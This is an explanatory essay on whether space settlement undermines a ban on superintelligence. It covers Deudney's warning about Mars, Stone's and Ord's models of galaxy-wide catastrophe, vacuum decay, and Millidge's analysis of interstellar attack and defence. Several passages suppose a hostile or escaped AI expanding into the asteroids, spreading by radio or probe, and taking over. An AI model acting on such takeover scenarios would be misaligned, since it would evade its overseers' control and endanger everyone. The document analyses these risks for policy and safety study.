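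A secret base would still need someone to bring it chips. As long as all chip factories are on Earth and inspectors can count their output, distance within the solar system is a manageable problem. Enforcement becomes much harder once someone elsewhere can make chips. Today's most advanced factories rely on thousands of suppliers, so a small settlement could not simply copy one. But it might be able to make older, less efficient chips decades before it could make advanced ones, and compensate by using more of them.

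### Deudney's warning about Mars

Supporters of settling Mars usually want a colony that could survive if the ships from Earth stopped coming. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that this independence would make the colony dangerous. Once a colony can feed itself and make its own machines, Earth can no longer control it by withholding supplies.

Deudney expects the two societies to grow apart. Settlers would live with low gravity, strong radiation and the constant danger of life-support failure, so they would have good reasons to alter their bodies and to use technologies that people on Earth had restricted. After some generations, the inhabitants of the two planets might differ biologically as well as politically. They would share no government, and each would have reason to fear the other. The ability to move asteroids, useful for protecting a planet,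 would also let them bombard one. States on Earth that had accepted limits on dangerous technology would then face a rival that had not, and they might abandon the limits to keep up.

A young colony would have far more work than workers, which would give it a strong motive to automate. Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has campaigned for Mars settlement since the 1990s, regards the labour shortage as an advantage. In *The Case for Mars* (1996), he predicts that it will make Martians inventive and that they will earn money by licensing their inventions to Earth. If he is right about the incentives, Mars would be among the first places to want an exemption from limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence.

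Some supporters of space settlement don't expect Earth's law to apply in the settlements. SpaceX, the firm most likely to carry settlers to Mars, took this view in the 2020 terms of service for its internet network, Starlink. The terms described Mars as a "free planet" and said that no government on Earth had authority over activities there. But a company's contract can't release the United States from its duty under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to supervise American settlers.

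One reply to Deudney is that a self-sufficient colony is a very distant prospect. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith share many of Deudney's worries but show how much is still unknown, including whether people can safely have children in Martian gravity. If a colony needs shipments from Earth for a century or more, Earth keeps its means of control for that long. Very capable AI could make a colony self-sufficient much sooner. A ban that kept such AI from the settlers would therefore keep them dependent on Earth for longer, which would make the ban easier to enforce.

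Others answer that a second settled planet is insurance. Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that people would need Mars as a refuge if AI turned against humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there, according to a 2017 Vanity Fair account. A colony would be better insurance against an asteroid strike or a pandemic on Earth than against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build rockets. Deudney's critics can fairly say that his book gives less weight to asteroid strikes and pandemics than to the disasters that settlement might cause.

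Deudney also moves rather quickly from independence to hostility. Canada and Australia became independent of Britain without becoming its enemies, and independent states have joined treaties against nuclear tests and chemical weapons. An independent Mars might agree to ban superintelligence because its own people feared it. But Earth would then have to rely on Martian consent, and it would need inspectors on Mars to know whether the Martians were complying.

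### Could an unrestrained rival outgrow Earth?

Deudney would rather keep people out of deep space, but there is also an argument for expanding into it. An AI that escaped control, or a state that ignored the ban, could send machines to the asteroids and build an industry there. If that industry grew far larger than Earth's economy, restraint on Earth would no longer protect anyone. On this argument, those who obeyed the ban would have to expand into space first, probably with a powerful AI of their own to defend what they held.

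Some of this reasoning comes from work on competition between powers in general. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate without a war, and treats space resources as one possible route. *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sets out the idea that if an AI with bad aims has a good strategy for gaining influence, people with similar resources and AI of their own can usually copy it and keep their share of influence. A side that refuses to copy the other's expansion into space gives up that protection.

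The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so an economy that ran on all the sunlight falling on Earth could double its energy use only about 13 times. An economy that could spread through the solar system could double it about 31 more times before using the Sun's whole output. The FCC (2026), in its public notice on SpaceX's application, quoted the company's description of its satellites as a "first step" towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power. A million satellites of 200 kilowatts each would use about one part in two thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

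By the same arithmetic, enforcers would have time to act. A hostile industry that began with one gigawatt would need about 14 doublings to match humanity's present energy use, which would take 14 to 29 years at Binder's rate of one doubling every year or two. Spacecraft could reach any part of the asteroid belt well before then. The law-abiding side would need good telescopes and a force able to destroy a small installation early, and it could have both without settling the solar system itself. But if the hostile industry doubled every month, as some people expect of a superintelligence, it would catch up in little more than a year, before most spacecraft could arrive.

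A ban on superintelligence also might not make Earth poor or slow to develop. People could still direct ordinary automated machines to build mines and solar power stations in space. A rival with smarter machines would grow faster, but perhaps only modestly so if both sides had to wait equally long for furnaces to heat up and spacecraft to arrive.

The defensive AI is the most troubling part of the proposal. A system able to defend the asteroid belt against a superintelligence would probably have to be a superintelligence, and if its builders could not control it, they would have created the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent. Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem when he says that people can't copy a hostile AI's strategy if they don't know how to make an AI that reliably pursues their own goals. Other governments also could not easily tell a defensive expansion from a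 conquest. China could see an American fleet of self-expanding machines as a reason to build its own, and each side could truthfully say that it was only responding to the other.

The Outer Space Treaty offers limited help. Article II forbids states to claim territory in space, but the United States and several other countries hold that companies may own what they extract there. If that view prevails, whoever arrives first with the most machines could take much of the material without claiming any territory. An agreement limiting how fast anyone may build industry in space, with inspections at launch sites, would address the powers' fear of being outgrown by rivals more directly than a race would. Such an agreement would be easiest to reach while all the machines still have to be launched from Earth.

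## Does settling more star systems make a catastrophe more likely?

Anyone who wanted to build a forbidden AI today would have to do it on Earth, or with chips from Earth. If people settled the whole galaxy, they could build it in any of perhaps 100 billion star systems, nearly all of them out of reach of enforcers from Earth. Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, argues that a galaxy with so many independent colonies would almost certainly destroy itself in the end, even if each colony were very unlikely to be the cause.

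The first premise is that self-spreading catastrophes are possible. These are disasters that start in one place and can spread to destroy settlements everywhere. A nuclear war would be confined to one planet, and an exploding star would harm only nearby systems. Stone lists ten kinds of disaster that might reach much further, including a hostile superintelligence, self-replicating probes that hunt for life, and vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

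The second premise is that any sufficiently advanced colony could cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive is mercy, because someone might see the end of everything as the only way to stop suffering on an astronomical scale.

The third premise is that small chances add up. Suppose each colony has the same chance *p* of starting such a catastrophe in any century, and the colonies act independently. With *N* colonies, the chance that at least one of them has started a catastrophe after *t* centuries is

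*1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)*

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given colony starts the catastrophe in a given century, is one in a billion. Over a million years, a single colony would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting it. The chance that at least one colony did so would be 63 per cent with 100,000 colonies and more than 99.99 per cent with a million.

Stone is certain that both superintelligence and self-replicating probes are possible, and estimates an 80 per cent chance that a hostile superintelligence would end a galactic civilisation and a 75 per cent chance that self-replicating probes would. Stone calls these figures best guesses, and they are not based on any calculation. They also concern only the first premise, because Stone gives no figure for *p*.

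In a milder sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) puts the chance that any such catastrophe is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". Superintelligence is no longer one of the four dangers that worry Stone most, although the self-replicating spacecraft on that list would carry a superintelligence.

### Griefers and Hobbesian wars

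The idea that one colony is enough to cause a catastrophe goes back to the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, who in 2015 imagined an attack by "griefers", a gaming term for players who enjoy ruining other people's games. The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes the scenario. The griefers build a self-replicating probe and program it to find a solar system with plenty of planetary material. There it takes the planets apart and turns them into computers that capture all the star's light. The computers search nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or radio signals, and fire an array of lasers powered by the star's entire output at any they find. The beam would have a range of hundreds of light-years, and copies of the probe could carry the attack across the rest of the galaxy.

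Stross describes how a weak group could do unlimited damage. The griefers need only one working probe, because it gathers its own materials and power. Stross was answering *The end of the worlds*, in which Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, looked for disasters that could end an interplanetary civilisation. Sandberg concluded that the most likely disaster would have to copy or sustain itself, spread through space and tend to follow those who fled. Greater intelligence would make it more effective, so he counted hostile AI among the candidates.

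Settling more star systems could also lead to disaster through war. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, applies the argument of Deudney's *Dark Skies*, then unpublished, to planets around other stars. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a ruler would live in fear of one another and sometimes strike first, and Torres expects the same of societies on different planets. Torres concludes that annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe.

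This gives colonies a reason to attack, which Stone's formula doesn't require. It could also make the risk grow faster than the number of colonies, since 1,000 colonies form almost half a million pairs of possible enemies. But the argument depends on how settlers would think and fight, which nobody can know. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed. He agreed that any discussion of settlement should include the possibility of vast suffering, but he feared that sceptical arguments like this might delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

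### Six planets might be safer than a million

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the argument that chances of catastrophe accumulate as settlements multiply is more robust than the arguments about space wars. In a comment on Stone's essay, he offered a simple model that also counts the benefits of settlement. If a local disaster kills everyone on one planet, people from other planets can resettle it. But each new planet also adds another place where a self-spreading catastrophe could begin.

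Ord gives each planet a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything. For small *N*, the total risk per century is roughly

*0.1^N + N/1,000,000*

The first term is the chance that all the planets destroy themselves in the same century, and the second is the chance that one of them destroys everything.

| Planets | All destroy themselves | One destroys everything | Total risk per century |
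|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.00071% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% | 1% |
| 105,000 | practically zero | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The total risk is lowest with six planets. A seventh would reduce the first risk by 0.9 in a million and increase the second by one in a million. With about 105,000 planets, civilisation would be no safer than on one.

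Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the best number of planets stays small under quite different assumptions. If the chance of destroying everything were one in a billion, the best number would rise only from six to nine. If each planet had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself every century, it would be 19. Ord also assumes that survivors can resettle a dead planet before the next century's disasters. A civilisation whose ships took several centuries to reach the nearest star would need more planets for the same protection.

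If a forbidden superintelligence killed only the people who built it, the disaster would be local, and settling more star systems would be an excellent precaution. But if it could travel to other colonies and destroy them, each new settlement would add to the danger.

### Would the chance per colony stay the same?

To keep their total risk at 1 per cent per century, 100 billion settled star systems could each contribute no more than about one in ten trillion. Ord thinks humanity might bring its own risk down to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries without great difficulty, but he is less sure that one in ten trillion is possible. He adds that the actual probability would have to be this low, but nobody would have to be 99.99999999999 per cent sure of having achieved it.

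Stone's conclusion that disaster is nearly certain also depends on the total risk not falling towards zero. If the total risk began at 1 per cent per century and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 90 per cent. But during an expansion, each colony's risk has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows. If that number doubled every century, each colony's risk would have to fall by 55 per cent a century to keep the total falling by a tenth.

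There are reasons to expect *p* to fall. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who commented on Stone's essay, expects very capable AI to arrive long before widespread interstellar settlement. If people can make that AI safe, there would be plenty of time to find solutions. Sandberg doubted that civilisations would reliably do foolish things with risky physics. However, a new safeguard could take 100,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, and instructions for a dangerous machine would travel just as fast.

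Having fewer colonies that could cause a catastrophe would also lower the risk. Ord suggests that most settlements might contain only robots that gather energy, or people who live happily with simple technology. Others might house people in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. *N* would then be the number of remaining settlements. A ban on superintelligence could have a similar effect if colonies needed a superintelligence to build the dangerous machines, but the ban would have to hold in every colony.

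Adding people may not increase the risk in the same way as adding colonies. Ord thinks a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens, so doubling its population wouldn't necessarily double its risk. The formula should therefore count independent governments rather than people, and enforcement inside each colony is especially valuable.

Part of the uncertainty about *p* doesn't accumulate at all, as Michael St. Jules pointed out in another comment. Imagine two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. You pick one without knowing which it is, flip it again and again, and lose if it ever lands tails. However long you play, your chance of losing can't exceed the chance that you picked the fair coin. Similarly, if *q* is the chance that self-spreading catastrophes are possible in the first place, the overall chance of one is

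*q × [1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)]*

which never exceeds *q*. With Stone's own range for *q*, the chance of doom could therefore be no higher than 20 to 70 per cent, even with endless time and countless colonies. That fits Stone's remark in the comments that "probably" in the title meant just over 50 per cent.

A long period without a catastrophe is also evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a civilisation starts with a 50 per cent probability (*q*) that the danger is real, and believes that, if it is, the chance of a catastrophe per colony-century (*p*) is one in a billion. After a billion colony-centuries without a catastrophe, it should lower *q* to about 27 per cent. Stone replies that a galactic civilisation would need to tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999 per cent of the time, and doubts that it could. The doubt is reasonable, because the civilisation can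 gather this evidence only by taking the risk.

### Would the colonies act independently?

The formula assumes that each colony behaves independently of the others. If copies of the same AI with the same values ran every star system, almost all of them would refrain from a dangerous act or almost all would commit it, so the number of colonies would matter much less. Stone accepts this in the sequel and considers convergence on shared values one of the best reasons to be less alarmed. Values might converge because advanced civilisations discover the same moral truths, or because settlers take similar AI systems with them. OscarD, a commenter on the first essay, had already suggested making colonies alike to reduce the danger, but warned that this could deprive the galaxy of much of its freedom and variety.

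Shared values would do little to prevent accidents. Reading Stone made Ord notice that accident risk alone could grow more than a billionfold, even if all the colonies were well-meaning and cooperative. But accidents aren't wholly independent either. An experiment that can't trigger a catastrophe is safe no matter how many colonies repeat it. If it always triggers one, the first colony to try it destroys the rest, so the risk depends on whether any colony tries it. The danger grows with the number of colonies only where the outcome varies from case to case, as it does when a machine fails or one government in a billion ignores a warning.

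### The danger from physics

Vacuum decay comes closest to meeting Stone's first premise, because no colony could defend itself against it. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares a field to a boulder in a valley with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. If our vacuum is the higher valley, it is "metastable", and a field could quantum tunnel through the hill somewhere and produce a bubble of the deeper state.

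A very small bubble would collapse because forming its surface takes energy. That energy grows with the bubble's surface area, while the energy released grows with its volume, so a bubble above a critical size would expand, reach nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Calculations suggest that such a bubble is extremely unlikely to form by itself, even over a period far longer than the age of the universe. Stone's argument depends on a civilisation being able to trigger one.

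Stone, Saleh and colleagues wrote to 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the chance that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent. Seven gave figures of 70 per cent or more, seven gave 10 per cent or less, and six chose 50 per cent, often to say that nobody can know.

Respondents then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, while five put it at 90 per cent or more. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, although the individual answers they describe would give at least 25 per cent. Either average obscures how divided the respondents were. The sample is small, and some physicists declined to take part because they feared headlines about dangerous particle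 colliders.

Finnveden objected that Stone had confused whether vacuum decay is possible with whether someone could cause it. Stone's table put the chance that it is possible at 50 per cent, close to the survey's average for metastability, but the argument depends on the chance that someone could cause it, which is much lower. Stone answered that arbitrarily advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden replied that physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. His example shows that Stone's rule doesn't always hold, but it leaves open whether advanced technology could cause vacuum decay.

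*Destroying the universe*, a physics essay from 2026, calculates that creating a large enough bubble in the Higgs field, the field that gives particles their mass, to destroy the universe would take less than a kilojoule, about the energy needed to lift a 100-kilogram weight by a metre. But that energy would be hard to arrange, because a huge number of Higgs particles would have to converge on one point as a single, perfectly spherical wave. Ordinary collisions send particles off in particular directions amid a lot of debris. Producing even one Higgs particle with enough energy would take an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

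Physicists disagree about whether tiny black holes could also trigger vacuum decay, and making them might require galaxy-scale engineering. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay by any means at about 25 per cent, mostly because so little is known about quantum gravity.

Cosmic rays collide with far more energy than particles in any human accelerator, so existing colliders are safe. Four of the survey's respondents argued more broadly that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, nature would have done it already. But cosmic-ray collisions are mostly between two particles, and nature has probably never produced the precisely arranged collision of many particles that a civilisation might attempt.

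Even vacuum decay might not destroy everything. If settlers spread between galaxies at almost the speed of light, a bubble of decay that started behind them would never catch those at the frontier. In the essay's model, most settled galaxies would still be lost if many bubbles formed. If the bubbles travelled noticeably faster than the settlers, almost no settled galaxies would survive.

The risk of vacuum decay is only an indirect reason to limit AI. A colony could obey a ban on superintelligence and still build an accelerator that triggers it, though the colony would probably take much longer to work out how. An authority trying to prevent vacuum decay would have more reason to watch for enormous machines than for data centres, and enormous machines are much easier to see.

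### Would settlement make humanity safer?

Philosophers were already arguing about whether settlement would protect humanity before Stone's essay appeared. Many people who want to prioritize preventing extinction believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will soon become very low. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average. Preventing a disaster in this century would then be worth much less than it seems, because another would probably follow soon. Thorstad also thinks that settling space is unlikely to reduce the risk enough to change this.

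Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that settlement could greatly lower the risk, because humanity would survive if only some of the colonies did. Rendall expects war between distant planets to be difficult and mostly pointless, as it once was between Europe and the Americas. Colonies that had few dealings with one another would also have few reasons to fight.

Rendall takes hostile AI more seriously, because it could spread by radio. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that unaligned AI, like vacuum collapse, would probably affect every planet if it affected one. But software needs somebody to receive and run it. Some settlers would leave Earth to escape its dangers, and they might refuse all outside messages, perhaps using their own superintelligence to block them. If a few of these colonies succeeded, humanity could have a long future even if most settlements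 died. In Ord's model, their isolation would turn some catastrophes that now threaten every planet into local ones. Rendall accepts that isolation wouldn't help against vacuum collapse.

Rendall suggests that some colonies might give up modern technology altogether, but Kai Williams, commenting on the essay, pointed out that people on another planet would probably need technology at least as good as ours to stay alive. If such a colony relied on a superintelligence for protection, it would also run the risk that a ban is meant to remove.

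Another commenter, titotal, doubted that silence would protect them. A superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone wouldn't need a radio receiver, because it could send a probe, which is much easier than sending colonists. Today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits at such distances, and that a colony that saw the probe coming would probably have the advantage.

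## Does defence beat attack across interstellar distances?

A hostile superintelligence in one colony would endanger people elsewhere only if it could reach and overcome them. The defender would probably have a large advantage between galaxies, but the contest would be much more even between neighbouring stars, where an unprepared young colony would be easy to destroy.

The fullest analysis comes from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who in 2025 worked through an imaginary war between Andromeda and the Milky Way. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold it in a 2026 video. Millidge assumes that each side controls a whole galaxy's energy and has invented every useful technology, but that neither can travel or signal faster than light. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more energy than the defender and would rarely wipe out a prepared opponent. He is not a physicist and warned that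 some details might be wrong.

### A war between two galaxies

Lasers strike without warning because no signal can outrun the beam. Millidge imagines an attacker combining the light of many stars into a beam of 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, which such a beam would deliver in two milliseconds. Millidge and Wiblin both give a time in microseconds, which is too short by a factor of a hundred or more, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

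The attacker's difficulty is knowing where to aim. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict the target's movement over 5 million years. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. But a space habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of that period would end up about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position, roughly 35 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

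The beam would also spread on the way. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique of Millidge's essay, points out that Millidge's mirrors, thousands of kilometres across, are far too small to keep it narrow. At the distance of Andromeda, an infrared beam from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a circle nearly 60 million kilometres across. To narrow it to 600 kilometres, the attacker would need an array about 100 million kilometres wide. The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which is too high. A civilisation that ran a galaxy might be able to build an array 100 million kilometres wide, but long-range lasers would be much harder to build than Millidge assumed.

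A relativistic projectile, an object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light, needs no explosives, because at 0.9 of light speed each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. It can also correct its aim as it approaches. During the last tens of thousands of years of flight, its sensors could survey the defender's galaxy and locate a moving habitat for it to steer towards.

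Because the projectile is slower than light, the defender may see it coming. If the launch is visible, its light arrives after a time *d/c* and the projectile after *d/v*, so the defender has at most

*warning time = d/v − d/c*

At 0.9 of light speed, a defender would have about 280,000 years' warning of a projectile launched from Andromeda (Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000). If the defender misses the launch, the same formula applies, with *d* as the distance at which someone first spots the projectile. At 1,000 light-years, the warning would be 110 years. Sentinels in deep space could spot a faint object farther out, but their alarm would travel no faster than light, so the warning still couldn't be longer than the formula gives.

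The defender could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Lasers could burn material off its surface, which would blind its sensors and push it sideways, and a small push early on makes it miss by a wide margin. According to the anonymous critique, the push would not be small, because deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10^20 joules. But launching it at 0.9 of light speed would take about 10^26 joules, so even on the critique's figure the attacker would use about a million times as much energy as the defender.

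Invasion fleets look weakest of all, because they have to slow down when they arrive. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that to brake, the ships must carry the fuel for it all the way and point their exhaust at the people they are attacking.

The fuel a rocket needs for braking rises steeply with its arrival speed. Engineers have proposed fusion rockets with exhaust speeds of about 3 per cent of light speed. If such a rocket arrived at a tenth of light speed, it would need to weigh 28 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that came to a stop. If it arrived at half light speed, it would need to weigh about 90 million tonnes for every tonne that stopped. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between the stars without fuel, but the drag would make it glow in every direction.

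Ships that enforced a ban on AI would have to brake too. A 1,000-tonne ship slowing from half light speed over five years would shed energy at an average of about 90 terawatts, more than four times humanity's present energy use. Today's best space telescopes could barely detect that from a light-year away, but a colony that expected the ships would know where to look.

### How a galaxy could defend itself

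Millidge mainly advises defenders to stop living near stars. Engineers would draw the hydrogen out of the stars and share it among billions of habitats, which would burn it in fusion reactors and change course at random. Wiblin quotes Millidge as saying that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

This protection would have drawbacks. Habitats that kept changing course would waste fuel, and computers spread across light-years would have to wait years for one another's results. A civilisation that wanted very large, fast minds would have to pack its computers closely together, and a dense cluster is the kind of target a laser attack needs. It couldn't wait until it saw a threat to scatter them, because a laser attack would leave no time to do so. The anonymous critique adds that dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That is true, but Millidge's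 habitats can be visible as long as the attacker has no single place worth hitting.

The defender would also need telescopes and radar throughout the galaxy and far outside it, with enough spares to keep working after the first attack. Clouds of dust along the likely approaches would help, because a one-milligram grain hits a craft moving at 0.9 of light speed with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT. Even without added dust, an attacker would have to protect its craft from the ordinary gas and dust in space. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) examines the damage this material would do to small craft at 5 to 50 per cent of light speed, and treats protection against it as an engineering problem for any such mission.

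Hidden weapons would let the defender strike back after a surprise attack. That would give the attacker a reason not to strike, though it wouldn't protect anyone from the first blow. The defender would also need forces to hunt down the few self-replicating probes that might slip through during a long bombardment. Millidge considers these probes the attacker's best long-term chance, because they could hide among the wreckage, multiply and build lasers close enough to hit moving targets.

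Millidge's suggestion that habitats could shelter from lasers behind a large black hole looks like a mistake. As noted in the critique, a black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and can focus it on the region behind.

The critique's most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equally strong opponents. If one side had a million times the other's resources, it could tolerate wasting energy. Millidge does consider one unequal case and finds that it could take fairly few resources to destroy an inexperienced civilisation in a surprise attack.

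### The same weapons from Proxima Centauri

Millidge also says that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, a qualification that Wiblin's retelling leaves out. Millidge still gives defence a small advantage there, but only if the defender has dispersed and keeps moving.

The table compares an attack on our solar system from Andromeda with one from Proxima Centauri.

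| | From Andromeda | From Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a laser's aiming information on arrival | 5 million years | 8.5 years |
| Warning of a projectile at 0.5 of light speed | 2.5 million years | 4.2 years |
| Warning at 0.9 of light speed | 280,000 years | under 6 months |
| Warning at 0.99 of light speed | 25,000 years | 16 days |
| How far a habitat strays after changing speed by 1 metre a second | 160 billion km | 270,000 km |
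| Mirror width that focuses an infrared laser on an Earth-sized spot | 4.5 million km | 8 km |

An 8-kilometre mirror is a large engineering project, but it doesn't require the resources of a galaxy. A civilisation that captured all the light of Proxima, a dim red star, could deliver enough heat to boil away Earth's oceans in under two hours.

Lukas Finnveden expects defence to win mainly because an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area from very far away, and targets can defeat this by moving unpredictably. Over the 4.2 light-years from Proxima, small movements would not be enough. An attacker with the star's whole output could widen the beam to cover everywhere a habitat could have reached by changing its speed by one metre a second, and the habitat would still receive about 2,000 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. To be safe, the habitat would have to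 be able to change its speed by something like 100 metres a second, which would reduce the intensity to a fifth of sunlight. Spacecraft can easily do that, but Earth can't.

Projectiles from Proxima would also leave the defender much less time. Suppose one is heading for Earth at 0.9 of light speed. If Earth saw the launch and immediately fired a laser at it, a sideways push of less than a metre a second would make it miss. If Earth first saw it one light-hour away, less than seven minutes would remain before impact, and the push would have to be about 30 kilometres a second.

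Even if the defender saw the launch clearly, it would struggle to push the projectile off course early, because the defender's beam spreads too. A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide could focus infrared light on a two-metre spot only out to roughly the distance of Jupiter. Beyond that, most of the light would miss a small projectile. The projectile could also steer back on course until it ran out of fuel or lost its sensors.

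A young colony is weak in both attack and defence. With one gigawatt of power, it would need almost four years to accelerate one kilogram to 0.9 of light speed, even if its equipment wasted no energy. It would have to double its power about 27 times to shine a laser on Earth as strongly as the Sun does, which would make the planet uninhabitable if it lasted. At the growth rates that Binder estimated for an automated economy, these doublings would take 27 to 55 years.

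The same colony would be nearly helpless if attacked. Its people would live in a few fixed settlements on a planet whose orbit astronomers at home knew precisely. A one-tonne projectile at 0.9 of light speed would strike with the energy of 28,000 megatons of TNT, several times the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Accelerating it to that speed would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in ten weeks. Nobody can build such a weapon today, but a society that could send settlers to other stars at high speed would already have much of the technology.

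An attacker who wanted to capture a colony's factories or people, rather than destroy them, would have to send ships that could brake on arrival, with all the difficulties that Millidge describes. Conquest between neighbouring stars might therefore remain difficult even if destruction became easy, and a colony's safety would depend heavily on what its enemies wanted.

### Does the balance change with distance?

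Sandberg also thinks the answer depends on scale. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he says distance makes people safer, because a missile fired at an enemy on Mars would take months to arrive and the enemy could move away in that time. But in Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, which makes lasers, missiles and debris very dangerous.

Farther out, Sandberg sees no steady trend. War might at first become harder as people spread through space. Better ships could then make war easier again by bringing every solar system within easy reach. At the scale of a galaxy, war might become harder because a campaign would take so long, but he calls this very unclear. He is confident only about the largest scale, where the expansion of the universe eventually prevents even signals from crossing between distant regions.

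Experts disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage even in Earth orbit, the one place on Sandberg's list where armed forces already operate. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) calls it a misperception that attack has the advantage there. Townsend argues that this belief worsens the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself frighten others into arming, because it leads states to dismiss ways of reassuring one another. Two star systems could face the same dilemma, much as Torres expects, and would find it hard to reassure each other when messages take years to arrive.

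### The case for attack

Jordan Stone made the boldest claim for attack, arguing in the first of the two essays on galactic disasters that destructive power will always outgrow defence at the limits of technology. People took thousands of years to build today's countries, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. A self-replicating probe carrying a superintelligence could study a defence, redesign itself and try again. A machine not trying to survive would be even more dangerous, because it could use weapons that would also destroy it, such as vacuum decay.

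The nuclear example shows that destroying is quicker than building, but not that attackers win at every distance. Missiles on Earth arrive within about half an hour and fall on cities that can't move. A defender with years of warning and habitats that could move would be in a much better position. A clever probe would also face a clever defender, who could study the probe's weapons and would usually have far more material to work with.

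Stone described this as a minority view among the people Stone had discussed the question with, and the sequel takes nearly the opposite position. It says that basic physics probably settles the matter in favour of defence, although the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. But Stone still worries that self-replicating spacecraft released into uninhabited space could gather strength before anybody opposed them.

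Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* makes a different case, which doesn't depend on unlimited technology. Branwen starts from the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had built up a nuclear arsenal. A first strike is tempting when the attacker can hit everywhere at once, each hit is devastating, nobody can block the attack, and the victim sees it coming too late to respond. Branwen argues that war between stars meets all four conditions even better than nuclear war does.

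Branwen's attackers creep into the outer reaches of the victim's solar system and push comets or asteroids towards the inner planets, instead of sending warships, which telescopes could see from a great distance. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres wide, and an attacker could blacken a chosen one with soot. An attacker could also accelerate a large body in another star system to a good fraction of light speed, with small motors to correct its aim. Blowing it up on the way wouldn't help, he argues, because the fragments would still arrive with the same total energy.

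The threat of revenge keeps nuclear powers on Earth from striking each other, and star systems could try the same thing. Branwen suggests a hidden fleet that listens for regular broadcasts from home and attacks if they stop. But revenge requires knowing whom to punish. On Earth, satellites track missiles back to their launch sites, and fallout carries chemical traces of the country that made the bomb. If a comet came from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, nothing about it would show who had pushed it. An attacker could also take an object from a second system and send it at a third, so that the survivors took revenge on the second.

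Branwen's physical examples vary in strength. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton, one of his examples, to 0.9 of light speed would take about 200,000 years of the Sun's entire output, and he concedes that the victim would notice. Fragments of a projectile matter only if the defender breaks it up late, since pieces that drift apart at a few metres a second for months before impact would mostly miss a planet. Comets are more practical weapons, but one that started from 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 45 years to fall inwards. The attackers' ships would also have to brake in the victim's solar system before they could push it. Millidge expects their exhaust to give them away, though a single small probe might still get through.

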